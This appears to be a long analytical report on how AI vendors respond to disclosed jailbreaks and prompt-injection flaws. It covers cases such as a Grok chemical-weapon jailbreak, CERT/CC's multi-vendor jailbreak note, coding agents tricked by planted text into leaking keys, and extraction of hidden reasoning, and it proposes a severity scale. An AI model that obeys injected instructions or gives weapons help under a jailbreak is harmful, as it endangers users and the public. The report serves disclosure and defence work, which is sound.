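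Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that outside the bounties there is no safe way to tell developers about a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreak reports. But an address does not guarantee that a report reaches anyone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found they had to approach people they knew on the right teams to get attention for a finding. Most researchers don't have the many contacts that Gleave has through FAR.AI's work.

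Google relies on feedback inside its products. Users who press the thumbs-down button have no place to describe a method of attack, get no receipt, and cannot find out whether Google did anything. On the form for unlawful content, Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. The button may still be useful to Google, since a flagged conversation could contain the whole jailbreak for Google to study. But a report of a universal jailbreak for weapons would be mixed in with complaints about rude answers.

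xAI's bounty rules send reports about its models to a safety mailbox, and Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025. He had found a universal jailbreak, and he attached screenshots of several harmful answers. They included redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. By August 2026, when he and Gleave published their article, he had received an automated response and nothing else.

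Barton-Cooper made the report and also advocates for a new reporting system, and a vendor ignoring a chemical weapons warning is a powerful example for his case. His is the only account of the exchange. Still, he makes a specific claim under his own name, and xAI could easily disprove it by producing a reply. He sent the report to the address xAI had chosen for such reports, so a wrong address can't explain the silence.

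An automated response doesn't show whether anyone read the report. When Barton-Cooper later tried the same jailbreak on newer Grok models, they resisted it much better than Grok 4 had in autumn 2025. xAI may have used his report, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. FAR.AI's July test suggests that any repair was limited, since Grok 4.5 was still easy to break by some other method. With a short reply, xAI could have told Barton-Cooper whether he still needed to warn someone.

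### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the American government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

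The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic does not explain how the report reached the government, or whether Amazon had sent it to Anthropic first. As employees of a Glasswing partner, the researchers had an existing connection to Anthropic, unlike Barton-Cooper, who was a stranger to xAI.

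Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Anthropic regards the jailbreak as minor. It writes that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. As a safety margin, Anthropic had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user could jailbreak them and still get help only with routine defensive work.

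Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it wanted its model back on sale. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's claims about its safeguards in general, but it is weaker evidence about how serious this jailbreak was. The comparison with other models is more useful, because anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

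A case in July makes the government's reaction look inconsistent. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol launched publicly on 9 July with White House approval. The model's system card disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks to find and exploit vulnerabilities. *Policy Pulse* describes the institute's finding as arguably worse than Amazon's. The different outcome may be partly because the institute was working by arrangement with OpenAI before release, which gave OpenAI a chance to respond before the public could use the model.

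After the suspension, Anthropic opened its unpaid HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Participants don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels. Anthropic was still inviting submissions on its page on 22 November 2026.

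### How the severity framework grades a report

Anthropic also concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The five levels run from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

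The assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
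| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the report is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that combines with other unfixed flaws.

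Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the level high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

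As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, because weaker models could do the same work. A rating that low would have given the government little reason to act. The GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks would score higher on breadth, because they worked across many tasks, and probably on capability gain, because they let the model work through long attacks.

Measuring severity against other available tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because blocking one source does little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But each vendor can make this argument about the others. If three companies sell equally capable models that are all easy to jailbreak, each could rate its own jailbreak as low severity because attackers could use the other two models, and none would hurry to fix anything. A vendor that leaves its model poorly protected also lowers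 the measured severity of jailbreaks in its competitors' models.

If two researchers find the same jailbreak and one posts it online while the other tells only Anthropic, the posted version gets a higher discoverability score. This is reasonable as a measure of urgency, since attackers can already use the posted version. But a vendor that used the scale to set payments would pay researchers less for reporting privately than for posting publicly. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, so the problem has not yet arisen there.

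The scale leaves some judgements to the assessor, who usually works for the vendor. Two people could disagree about whether a model has sped up an expert "significantly". The ban on lowering the final level helps only if the assessor chose the four scores honestly. Even so, when a scale is published, a researcher who disagrees with a rating can say which score is wrong. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty can't easily do that, because Anthropic grades their answers with an internal rubric.

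CJS covers only cyberattacks, so it could not grade Barton-Cooper's report of chemical weapons advice. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar system called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework has four parts, each scored from 0 to 3, and takes account of capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The forum is accepting comments until 21 December. Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a CJS partner, so the forum's scale could bring the two companies that pay for jailbreaks closer to grading them the same way.

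### Does a report about one jailbreak help?

Google argues against a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because it thinks they need long-term, cross-disciplinary work. Presumably, answering individual reports would take staff away from work on the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

The repairs of 2023 support Google's position, since new variants got past the blocks on both automated jailbreaks and the extraction of training data. The Fable 5 repair gives some support to the reply. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained its classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, so the classifier may also stop other prompts that lead to the same behaviour. But the figure of over 99% applies to the reported technique, and Anthropic has not given one for variants. The repair also made the model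 less useful to programmers, and a vendor that handled hundreds of reports this way might refuse a lot of legitimate work.

The value of a report depends on how many other jailbreaks remain and how many of them the repair also blocks. If a model has 200 working jailbreaks and a report helps the vendor block one, an attacker still has 199. If each report helps block a separate class of 50, four reports could close them all. In a model with only three jailbreaks left, even a repair that blocks only one removes a third of them. Reports should therefore help most where the safeguards are already good. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models held up in FAR.AI's test, are the companies that pay for reports, which fits this expectation. However, their safeguards may be good partly because of earlier reports, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two effects.

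OpenAI's latest results reflect both approaches. The company says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It mentions new training techniques, which are the kind of long-term work Google has in mind, and internal and external testing followed by repairs. It does not say how much each contributed.

Google may be able to make Gemini harder to break more quickly by copying its competitors' defences than by relying on long-term research or outside reports. FAR.AI published its leaderboard with a minimum standard for safeguards, which it says consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. FAR.AI has an interest in promoting its own standard, but the success of Fable 5 and Sol in the same tests suggests that better protection was already practical.

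A jailbreak report can be useful even if the vendor doesn't fix the problem immediately. A vendor that knows a technique can search its records for people who have used it. One aim of Anthropic's bounty is to test whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks. Google is helping to draft the CJS scale, so it evidently sees some use in assessing individual jailbreaks.

A vendor with many working jailbreaks could settle much of the disagreement by training a classifier on a few of them, then counting how many of the others it blocks and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

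## Do companies answer the same report differently?

When Rehberger reported the same image leak to Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft closed it months before OpenAI did. This suggests that OpenAI's delay was not only due to the difficulty of fixing the leak.

The best evidence for comparing companies comes from cases where one person reports the same flaw to several vendors. The finder's skill, reputation and patience are the same each time, so any difference in the answers comes from the vendors or their products. If we compare OpenAI's answer to one researcher with Anthropic's answer to another, any difference could also come from the researchers. Even with the same finder and flaw, the comparison is imperfect, because the same hidden instruction might expose a password in one product and nothing of value in another. Such cases are also rare.

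### Invisible characters in text

The precedent dates from before 2023, when Nicholas Boucher and colleagues described attacks that use invisible characters or characters that look identical to ordinary letters. The text looks normal on screen, but a language program receives something different. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that this might let someone hide documents or avoid content moderation. For example, a filter could miss a threat that its human target can read easily.

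Boucher's team reported the problem to the makers of several commercial language systems. According to Piao and colleagues, the team got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. Their account does not break down the responses by vendor, so it can't be used to determine which company did best. It does show that companies were slow to respond even before ChatGPT's bug bounty and the arguments over what it should cover.

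The weakness later became more serious. In 2022 invisible characters made a program misread a sentence, and by 2024 they could carry a prompt injection. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) notes that security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read certain invisible characters as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them. A vendor that had started filtering such characters after Boucher's report would probably have prevented some of this. It could not have deleted them all, because some have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and emoji.

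### An input that produced gibberish

In 2024 the IT consultant Mark Pesce was building a tool for a legal client when he found a prompt that made many companies' chatbots produce endless nonsense. He tried to report it, then wrote about the experience in *I stumbled upon LLM Kryptonite and no one wants to fix it*, an article for the technology news site The Register. In Stachelski's forum thread, *An interesting article on the state of LLMs (and reporting bugs)*, one programmer took the article to mean that the companies either did not care or had nobody who could see that the bug might be severe.

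The article brought Pesce more reader emails than he had received in the previous decade. Many readers wanted the prompt so they could crash chatbots themselves. One reader, a well-known figure in computer networking, offered to pass it to the right group at the large technology company where he worked. Pesce describes these emails in a second article, excerpted in Vumetric's *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024). By 10 July 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot no longer seemed to respond to the prompt in the same way, and Pesce concluded that someone had quietly patched them.

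Pesce saw the behaviour change, which is reasonable evidence of a repair, but he couldn't see why it changed. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so a single repair by OpenAI might explain the change in both products. The two rows for his report in the table below may therefore record one decision.

| Vendor and flaw | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Payment | Public notice |
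|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors, invisible characters | Little response | None announced | Most made none at the time, Piao and colleagues | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, gibberish from ChatGPT | No confirmed date | None announced | Apparently by July 2024, Pesce | None reported | Pesce's article |
| Microsoft, gibberish from Copilot | No confirmed date | None announced | Apparently by July 2024, Pesce | None reported | Pesce's article |

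Pesce complained of an "almost complete lack of bug reporting infrastructure" at the companies. This overstates the problem at OpenAI, which already had a bug bounty and a separate feedback form for problems with a model's behaviour, though he could easily have missed the form.

It is also unclear what kind of flaw Pesce had found. Endless gibberish doesn't reveal secrets or help anyone build a weapon. But it makes the chatbot useless to its user and ties up a server, and the CVE programme recognises loss of availability as a harm. OpenAI seems to have treated Pesce's prompt like the slow requests that Dropbox reported, which OpenAI limited without confirming a bug.

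### Two jailbreaks and seven vendors

On 25 April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211), a note on two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many companies' chatbots. According to the note, an attacker could use them to get instructions about controlled substances, weapons, phishing emails and malware. CERT/CC considers the jailbreaks low severity on their own but thinks the risk is higher because they work on so many systems. Two different people found the jailbreaks, but the vendors all received the report from CERT/CC.

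The first jailbreak affected products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. The second affected the same products except Meta's. Below the description, CERT/CC lists the vendors, the date it notified each one, and any statement the vendor sent back.

| Vendor | CERT/CC's notice | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Payment | Public notice |
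|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | Statement dated 27 March | Traditional jailbreak. Status "Not Affected" for the first, "Unknown" for the second | General promise to improve, DeepSeek | None reported | Statement in the note |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | No statement | None given. Status "Unknown" for both | No confirmed fix | None reported | No statement |
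| Meta | 18 March 2025 | No statement | None given. Status "Unknown" for both | No confirmed fix | None reported | No statement |
| X, for Grok | 8 April 2025 | No statement | None given. Status "Unknown" for both | No confirmed fix | None reported | No statement |
| Microsoft | No entry in the list | No entry | No entry | No confirmed fix | None reported | No entry |

DeepSeek's status is misleading on its own, because the only vendor listed as unaffected is also the only one that agreed in writing that it had a jailbreak. CERT/CC's description names DeepSeek among the products on which both jailbreaks worked, and DeepSeek did not deny it. The company looked at an example in which its model appeared to reveal internal parameters and a system prompt (the hidden instructions a vendor gives its model), and decided that the model had made these up. Since nothing real had leaked, DeepSeek called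 the matter a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability, and said it would keep improving the model's protection.

DeepSeek may well be right about the leak, because models do invent such details when asked. But its answer doesn't address the instructions on weapons and drugs, which are the harm CERT/CC describes. A traditional jailbreak could still count as a vulnerability under the broad definition in CERT/CC's guide.

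"Unknown" means that CERT/CC has no position from the vendor. It does not mean that the vendor's product resisted the jailbreaks, since the description names all six of these vendors' products as affected by at least one. Nor does it prove that nobody at Anthropic or Google read the notice. A company can repair a model without telling CERT/CC, or correspond with CERT/CC and decline to have anything published. Some may have done so, since the note says that various affected vendors have provided statements and altered their services. It doesn't name them, and its vendor list includes only DeepSeek's statement, which mentions no specific change. The claim might refer to private messages, or it might overstate what vendors did.

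The companies also had different amounts of time to respond before CERT/CC published its note. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and DeepSeek had 50 days, slightly more than the 45 in CERT/CC's policy. Meta had 38 and X had 17. A missing statement from X is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than one from OpenAI, although any of the companies could have sent a statement afterwards. CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April, four days after publishing it.

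The "Unknown" status means that a customer who reads the CERT/CC note can't learn whether Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT still has the problem. DeepSeek's customers can at least dispute the company's stated position. Microsoft's customers have even less information, because the note names Copilot as affected but has no entry for Microsoft. That gap isn't evidence against Microsoft, since CERT/CC may have left the company out by mistake or may never have contacted it.

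### Three coding agents and the same stolen keys

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported similar flaws to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, so their responses can be compared in more detail. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its Actions service can run a program automatically when someone proposes a change. Many projects use this service to start an AI agent and give it the digital keys it needs. Guan found that an outsider could plant instructions in the text the agent reads and make it hand over those keys. An attacker could then use them to run up charges on the project's AI account or, depending on the key, get into the project's code.

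Guan began with Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an agent that checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Guan submitted the flaw through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also take more sensitive data, such as access keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November Anthropic raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which is in the critical range, and paid him $100.

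Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Google accepted the report. GitHub closed it as "Informative", the label for a report that needs no action. It told him that the issue was already known and posed no significant security risk, and that its staff had been unable to reproduce the attack. These two reasons are hard to reconcile, since a company that knows an issue well should be able to reproduce it.

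Guan writes in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) that he contested the decision by analyzing the product's published code and showing GitHub that its engineers had built a filter specifically to stop this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and, in March 2026, paid him $500, calling the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and thanking him for starting some good internal discussions.

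| Vendor and product | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Payment | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | October or November 2025 | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | One command blocked, which Guan says an attacker can get around | $100 | Warning in the documentation, no CVE or advisory |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | No confirmed date | Accepted by the bounty | No confirmed fix | $1,337 | No CVE or advisory |
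| GitHub, Copilot Agent | No confirmed date | Known issue at first, then an architectural limitation | No confirmed fix, though GitHub said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 | No CVE or advisory |

Guan and Lyons both report that Google paid $1,337, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed. Guan's figure is more reliable because he received at least part of the money. The Next Web might mean only that Google had not announced the sum.

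The payments don't follow the severity. Anthropic rated the flaw critical but paid less than a tenth of what Google did. The amount matches the one mentioned in Anthropic's later bounty rules for reports that lead only to a warning in the documentation. Anthropic added such a warning, telling users to run the tool only on changes from people they trust. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". If so, a project that runs it on strangers' changes is at fault. But Anthropic also changed the tool to block the command Guan had used, so it evidently considered itself partly responsible.

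The three reports differed more than their shared name suggests. Claude's agent could start as soon as a stranger proposed a change, whereas someone at the victim's project had to assign the task to Copilot. GitHub had also given Copilot three more protections that the other two agents lacked. A reviewer at GitHub could reasonably have rated the danger lower than Anthropic did, at least until Guan showed that he had bypassed all three.

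Guan also notes that GitHub by default withholds a project's keys when a proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the code. Some projects override this default, but neither Guan nor the vendors say how many, so we don't know how many projects were at risk.

None of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory, and none answered when Lyons asked about it. Guan told her he was certain that some users had locked their setup to a vulnerable version, so an unannounced fix would not reach them. It is odd that the Microsoft subsidiary issued no CVE, because Microsoft issued CVEs for three sets of Copilot flaws on its own servers.

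### Hidden reasoning, reported twice

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide this reasoning from customers by sending it only in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could still read it. The exposed text included passwords and personal details from work logs that developers had published without knowing what the encrypted parts contained.

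The researchers reported the attacks to the three model vendors, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, before publishing. All three model vendors acknowledged the report, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked.

| Vendor | First human reply | Vendor's classification | Fix, and who confirms it | Payment | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Acknowledged, no confirmed date | None announced | Attack stopped working, the finders' retest | None reported | The finders' paper |
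| Anthropic | Acknowledged, no confirmed date | None announced | Attack stopped working, the finders' retest | None reported | The finders' paper |
| Google | Acknowledged, no confirmed date | None announced | Attack stopped working, the finders' retest | None reported | The finders' paper |
| Microsoft, for models sold through Azure | No confirmed reply | None announced | Still open in a paper of September 2026 | None reported | The finders' papers |

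The retest is more informative than an acknowledgement of receipt, which can be an automated email. Panfilov and colleagues report only that they could not repeat the attacks. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* credits the three companies with repairs on their servers, which is the most likely explanation. The companies may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked this way of using it, as OpenAI did with the prompts that extracted its training data.

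Green had already told the providers in May 2026 that customers could move encrypted reasoning from one conversation to another. Panfilov and colleagues quote Green as saying that the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov's team built on Green's work and gave the providers evidence of recovered passwords, and within about three months the attacks had stopped working. OpenAI similarly changed its response in 2024, after Rehberger followed a report of false memories with a demonstration that conversations could be stolen.

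The vendors may have ignored Green until someone embarrassed them, or they may have started on a repair in May without saying so. Changing how a service encrypts its data can break customers' programs and takes time to test. Neither Green's account nor the later paper shows which happened.

Microsoft's position is different because it also sells other companies' models through its Azure cloud service. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of extraction from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, both reached through Azure. The researchers told Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft before submitting the paper. Azure was still unpatched at the time of writing, so whether a customer had the fix could depend on where they bought access. Someone who read in August that the attack on Claude no longer worked would have had no reason to suspect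 that it still worked on Claude through Azure.

It is unclear who should have acted. Microsoft runs the service, but OpenAI and Anthropic designed the models and presumably know most about the encryption. With ordinary software, every reseller would have learned from a CVE which versions to replace.

### How much depends on the company?

Four companies appear in all or most of the recent cases, which allows a rough comparison across them.

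| Vendor | Jailbreaks, 2025 | Stolen keys, 2025 to 2026 | Hidden reasoning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No statement | Rated critical, partly blocked, paid $100 | Acknowledged, attack stopped |
| Google | No statement | Accepted, paid $1,337 | Acknowledged, attack stopped |
| OpenAI | No statement | Not among the three vendors | Acknowledged, attack stopped |
| Microsoft | No entry | GitHub refused, then paid $500 | Azure still open in September |

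Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave CERT/CC no statement about the jailbreaks, but all three acknowledged the report on hidden reasoning. The type of flaw therefore seems to predict the reply better than the vendor does, which matches the pattern in the vendors' written policies.

Comparisons between columns are weaker than comparisons within a column. Guan reported through bounty programmes, where vendors have promised to review submissions. CERT/CC sent its notice as a coordinator, and the only thing vendors could accept or reject was a line in a public document. The jailbreak note and the reports on hidden reasoning are also at least a year apart, and companies may have become more responsive in the meantime.

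Even within a column, two vendors can differ by chance. If each vendor's reviewer accepted or refused reports by tossing a coin, three vendors would disagree about a given report 75% of the time, and an observer might mistake this for a difference in policy. Chance may have played a part when GitHub gave Guan two different answers to the same report. If he had given up after the first, this section would show GitHub refusing a report that Anthropic considered critical. The same would be true if the finder had had less time or lacked the skill to take the product apart.

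The same caution applies to X's missing statement on Grok in April 2025, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI sent no statement either, and they had more time. The missing statement seems to fit with the automated response that Barton-Cooper got from xAI after October, but Barton-Cooper's report alone is more informative about xAI.

Microsoft has the weakest row in the table, but it also has the best record of public notices for its Copilot flaws. GitHub took Guan's report through HackerOne, Azure resells models that other companies built, and Copilot is Microsoft's own product. A researcher who reports a flaw to Microsoft may deal with different people and rules depending on the product, so for a company of that size it makes more sense to compare individual products.

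## Why do some reports get no answer?

In January 2025 the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch found that an attacker could use ChatGPT's web crawler, the program that fetches pages for the chatbot, to overload other people's websites. This was possible because OpenAI had not limited how many requests the crawler would send to one site at once. Flesch rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10. Posting as bflesch on the forum Hacker News, he said he spotted the flaw in ten minutes and spent a week trying to reach a human being.

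### Four kinds of silence

According to Flesch's advisory, which the AI Incident Database (2025) has copied, he posted to OpenAI's engineers on GitHub and emailed the security team at Microsoft, which owned the servers, but got no reply. He received only automated replies through other channels. He learned from OpenAI's disclosure address that the mailbox was no longer in use, and its support address sent a message, apparently written by AI, that pointed him to a help page. Microsoft's reporting form generated one email for each server address he had listed, and half an hour later another email closing each case.

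Staff at two platforms did reply to him. Bugcrowd's staff asked for videos and screenshots and, he says, refused to forward the report to OpenAI. He also sent HackerOne a copy meant for Cloudflare, which handles ChatGPT's web traffic, and HackerOne's staff closed it as "informative". OpenAI then disabled the faulty part of its service without writing to him, and his test stopped working.

The finder learns nothing about the flaw from any of these outcomes, but they have different causes. An unanswered email may never have reached a person. An automated reply shows only that the address exists. A rejection at triage is a decision the finder can dispute, as Guan did with GitHub. A fix without a reply protects users, but the finder may keep warning people about a flaw that no longer exists.

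Flesch is the only source for this account of the exchanges. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* repeats it, including his claim that the companies ignored or dismissed him until news outlets covered the flaw. He found the flaw in January and posted the advisory on the 10th, so the companies had at most ten days to respond before then. They had time to send a short reply, but not much time to fix the flaw. The order of events suggests that publicity prompted the fix, though OpenAI could already have been working on it.

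### Reports that stop at the triage platform

Bugcrowd can reject a report before OpenAI has seen it, though the finder may assume that OpenAI made the decision. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes such a case. PromptArmor had found a leak in the page where developers read their apps' conversations. It was the same kind of image leak that Rehberger had reported in ChatGPT in April 2023. When a developer opened the log, the leak could expose an app user's data, even if the app had blocked the malicious answer.

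PromptArmor reported the leak on 17 November 2025, sent step-by-step instructions three days later and answered questions on three more days. Bugcrowd closed the report as not applicable on 4 December, and PromptArmor published its findings. OpenAI then confirmed the vulnerability. It reopened the report on 22 January 2026, 66 days after the first submission, and indicated that a fix was under way.

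The same channel can work well. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher named Krut reported through Bugcrowd that an attacker could make ChatGPT's servers send requests inside OpenAI's cloud network. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it quickly, according to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

Krut's flaw belonged to a well-known class and threatened OpenAI itself, so a reviewer at an outside platform could easily see that it mattered. Flesch's flaw was also conventional, but it would have harmed the owner of an unrelated website. PromptArmor concedes that prompt injections are hard to fit into existing categories. Three reports are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a reviewer who works from a standard list is most likely to reject flaws that don't look like the ones on it.

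### Did the model leak the text or invent it?

When someone reports that a language model has leaked private data, triage staff have to work out whether the data is real, which is rarely in doubt with ordinary software. If a web shop shows a customer someone else's address, the address almost certainly came from the shop's records. But a language model can make up an address, a diagnosis or a set of company accounts.

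On 29 May 2025 a pseudonymous researcher told OpenAI that one of its models was returning answers that seemed meant for other users. The researcher had sent it long audio files to transcribe and got back fluent text in several languages on unrelated subjects. One answer was a financial analysis of a little-known Kazakh company. When the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search, it replied that it had no such data, which seemed to prove that the text came from someone else's session.

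The researcher says OpenAI sent an automated receipt and did not answer a follow-up on 10 June. Flesch had learned in January that OpenAI no longer used its disclosure mailbox, so the report may have gone to an address that few people read. On 15 July the researcher publicly warned, without giving technical details, that users' conversations were leaking. OpenAI's security team wrote the next morning, 48 days after the report.

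OpenAI explained that audio above a certain length was being cut to nothing. The model received an empty request, picked a random first fragment of text and continued from there. A fix was already live. The researcher then looked at the Kazakh accounts again, found that most of the figures were round and did not match public filings, and apologised for the mistake.

This explanation is convincing because the false figures support it and the person with the most reason to doubt it accepted it. The earlier test was misleading because ChatGPT can decline a question it can't answer, but a model that receives an empty request has no question to decline. There was still a real bug, since customers who paid for a transcript got an invented one with no error message. If OpenAI had sent its explanation in June, the researcher would probably not have raised a false alarm.

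Adam Uzonyi's 2026 report was closed at first but later earned a reward. He says that he was using ChatGPT normally when it showed him what looked like a stranger's medical information. According to Uzonyi, a reviewer closed his first report as "not reproducible", and the platform marked a follow-up as a duplicate of the earlier ones. After he filed again under an urgent title, the first report was back under review because a broader internal check had confirmed a technical fault that occurred only in narrow conditions. Bugcrowd's public record shows that the case ended with a P1 (critical) rating and a $2,000 payment.

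OpenAI's payment doesn't prove that Uzonyi saw a real patient's data. His abstract says OpenAI confirmed that he did, but he later writes that OpenAI did not confirm it. The second statement is safer because it fits the acknowledgement he reports from OpenAI, that the output "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information". OpenAI may have paid for the fault without establishing whether the information belonged to a real person, or who that person was.

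### What evidence would decide it?

Uzonyi proposes that someone check the vendor's records before closing a report that contains specific and consistent personal details. The check is a good idea, but such details are weak evidence that a report is correct, since the invented Kazakh accounts were also specific. A failure to reproduce the output is also weak evidence against a report, because the fault may occur only rarely.

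An outsider can test whether the claims in the model's text are true. If they are false, the model probably made them up. If they are true, the text could be a leak, but the model could also have memorised it from public web pages, as ChatGPT had with the passages that Nasr and colleagues extracted.

In a stronger test, the researcher stores a long random string in one of their own accounts and watches for it in another. No model could produce the string by chance, so its appearance in the second account would prove a leak. However, this works only if the researcher can reproduce the fault.

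The vendor has better evidence because it can look up the request and see what text the model received. If that text included another customer's file, the output was a leak. If the input was empty, as OpenAI says it was in the May case, the model invented the answer.

This check could miss one kind of leak. Some services save computing time by reusing stored calculations from earlier requests, and Uzonyi suspects that ChatGPT may have mixed up two users' calculations. The log might then show the right input even though the model had worked from another user's. To catch such a leak, staff would also have to search stored conversations and files for a distinctive phrase from the output. A match in another user's account would be strong evidence of a leak, but the search could miss it if that user had deleted the file.

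Reviewers at an outside triage platform presumably can't search OpenAI's customer records, so the first person to judge a report that depends on those records lacks the evidence to decide it. "Not reproducible" may then only mean that the reviewer couldn't check.

### The 94-day claim against Anthropic

Malinor (2026), in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, accuses Anthropic of leaving a serious jailbreak report without a substantive answer for 94 days. The original document, in a GitHub repository under the account name AIM-Nelson, describes a jailbreak that made several Claude models produce child sexual abuse material and content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

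By this account, the reporter first wrote to Anthropic on 17 February 2026 and eventually tried six Anthropic channels and eight American regulatory and oversight bodies. On 27 February, a person at Anthropic sent two messages 16 minutes apart, first thanking the reporter for "feedback and thoughtful suggestions" and then passing the matter to a security team. HackerOne dismissed both reports filed there. The reporter got no reply from the address that Anthropic's automated messages give for model safety issues. The reporter claims that the jailbreak also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April.

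Nobody independent has confirmed any of this. The reporter chose which emails and platform replies to copy into the repository. It rightly leaves out the model's answers, given what they allegedly contained, but without them outsiders can't judge whether the jailbreak was real or how serious it was.

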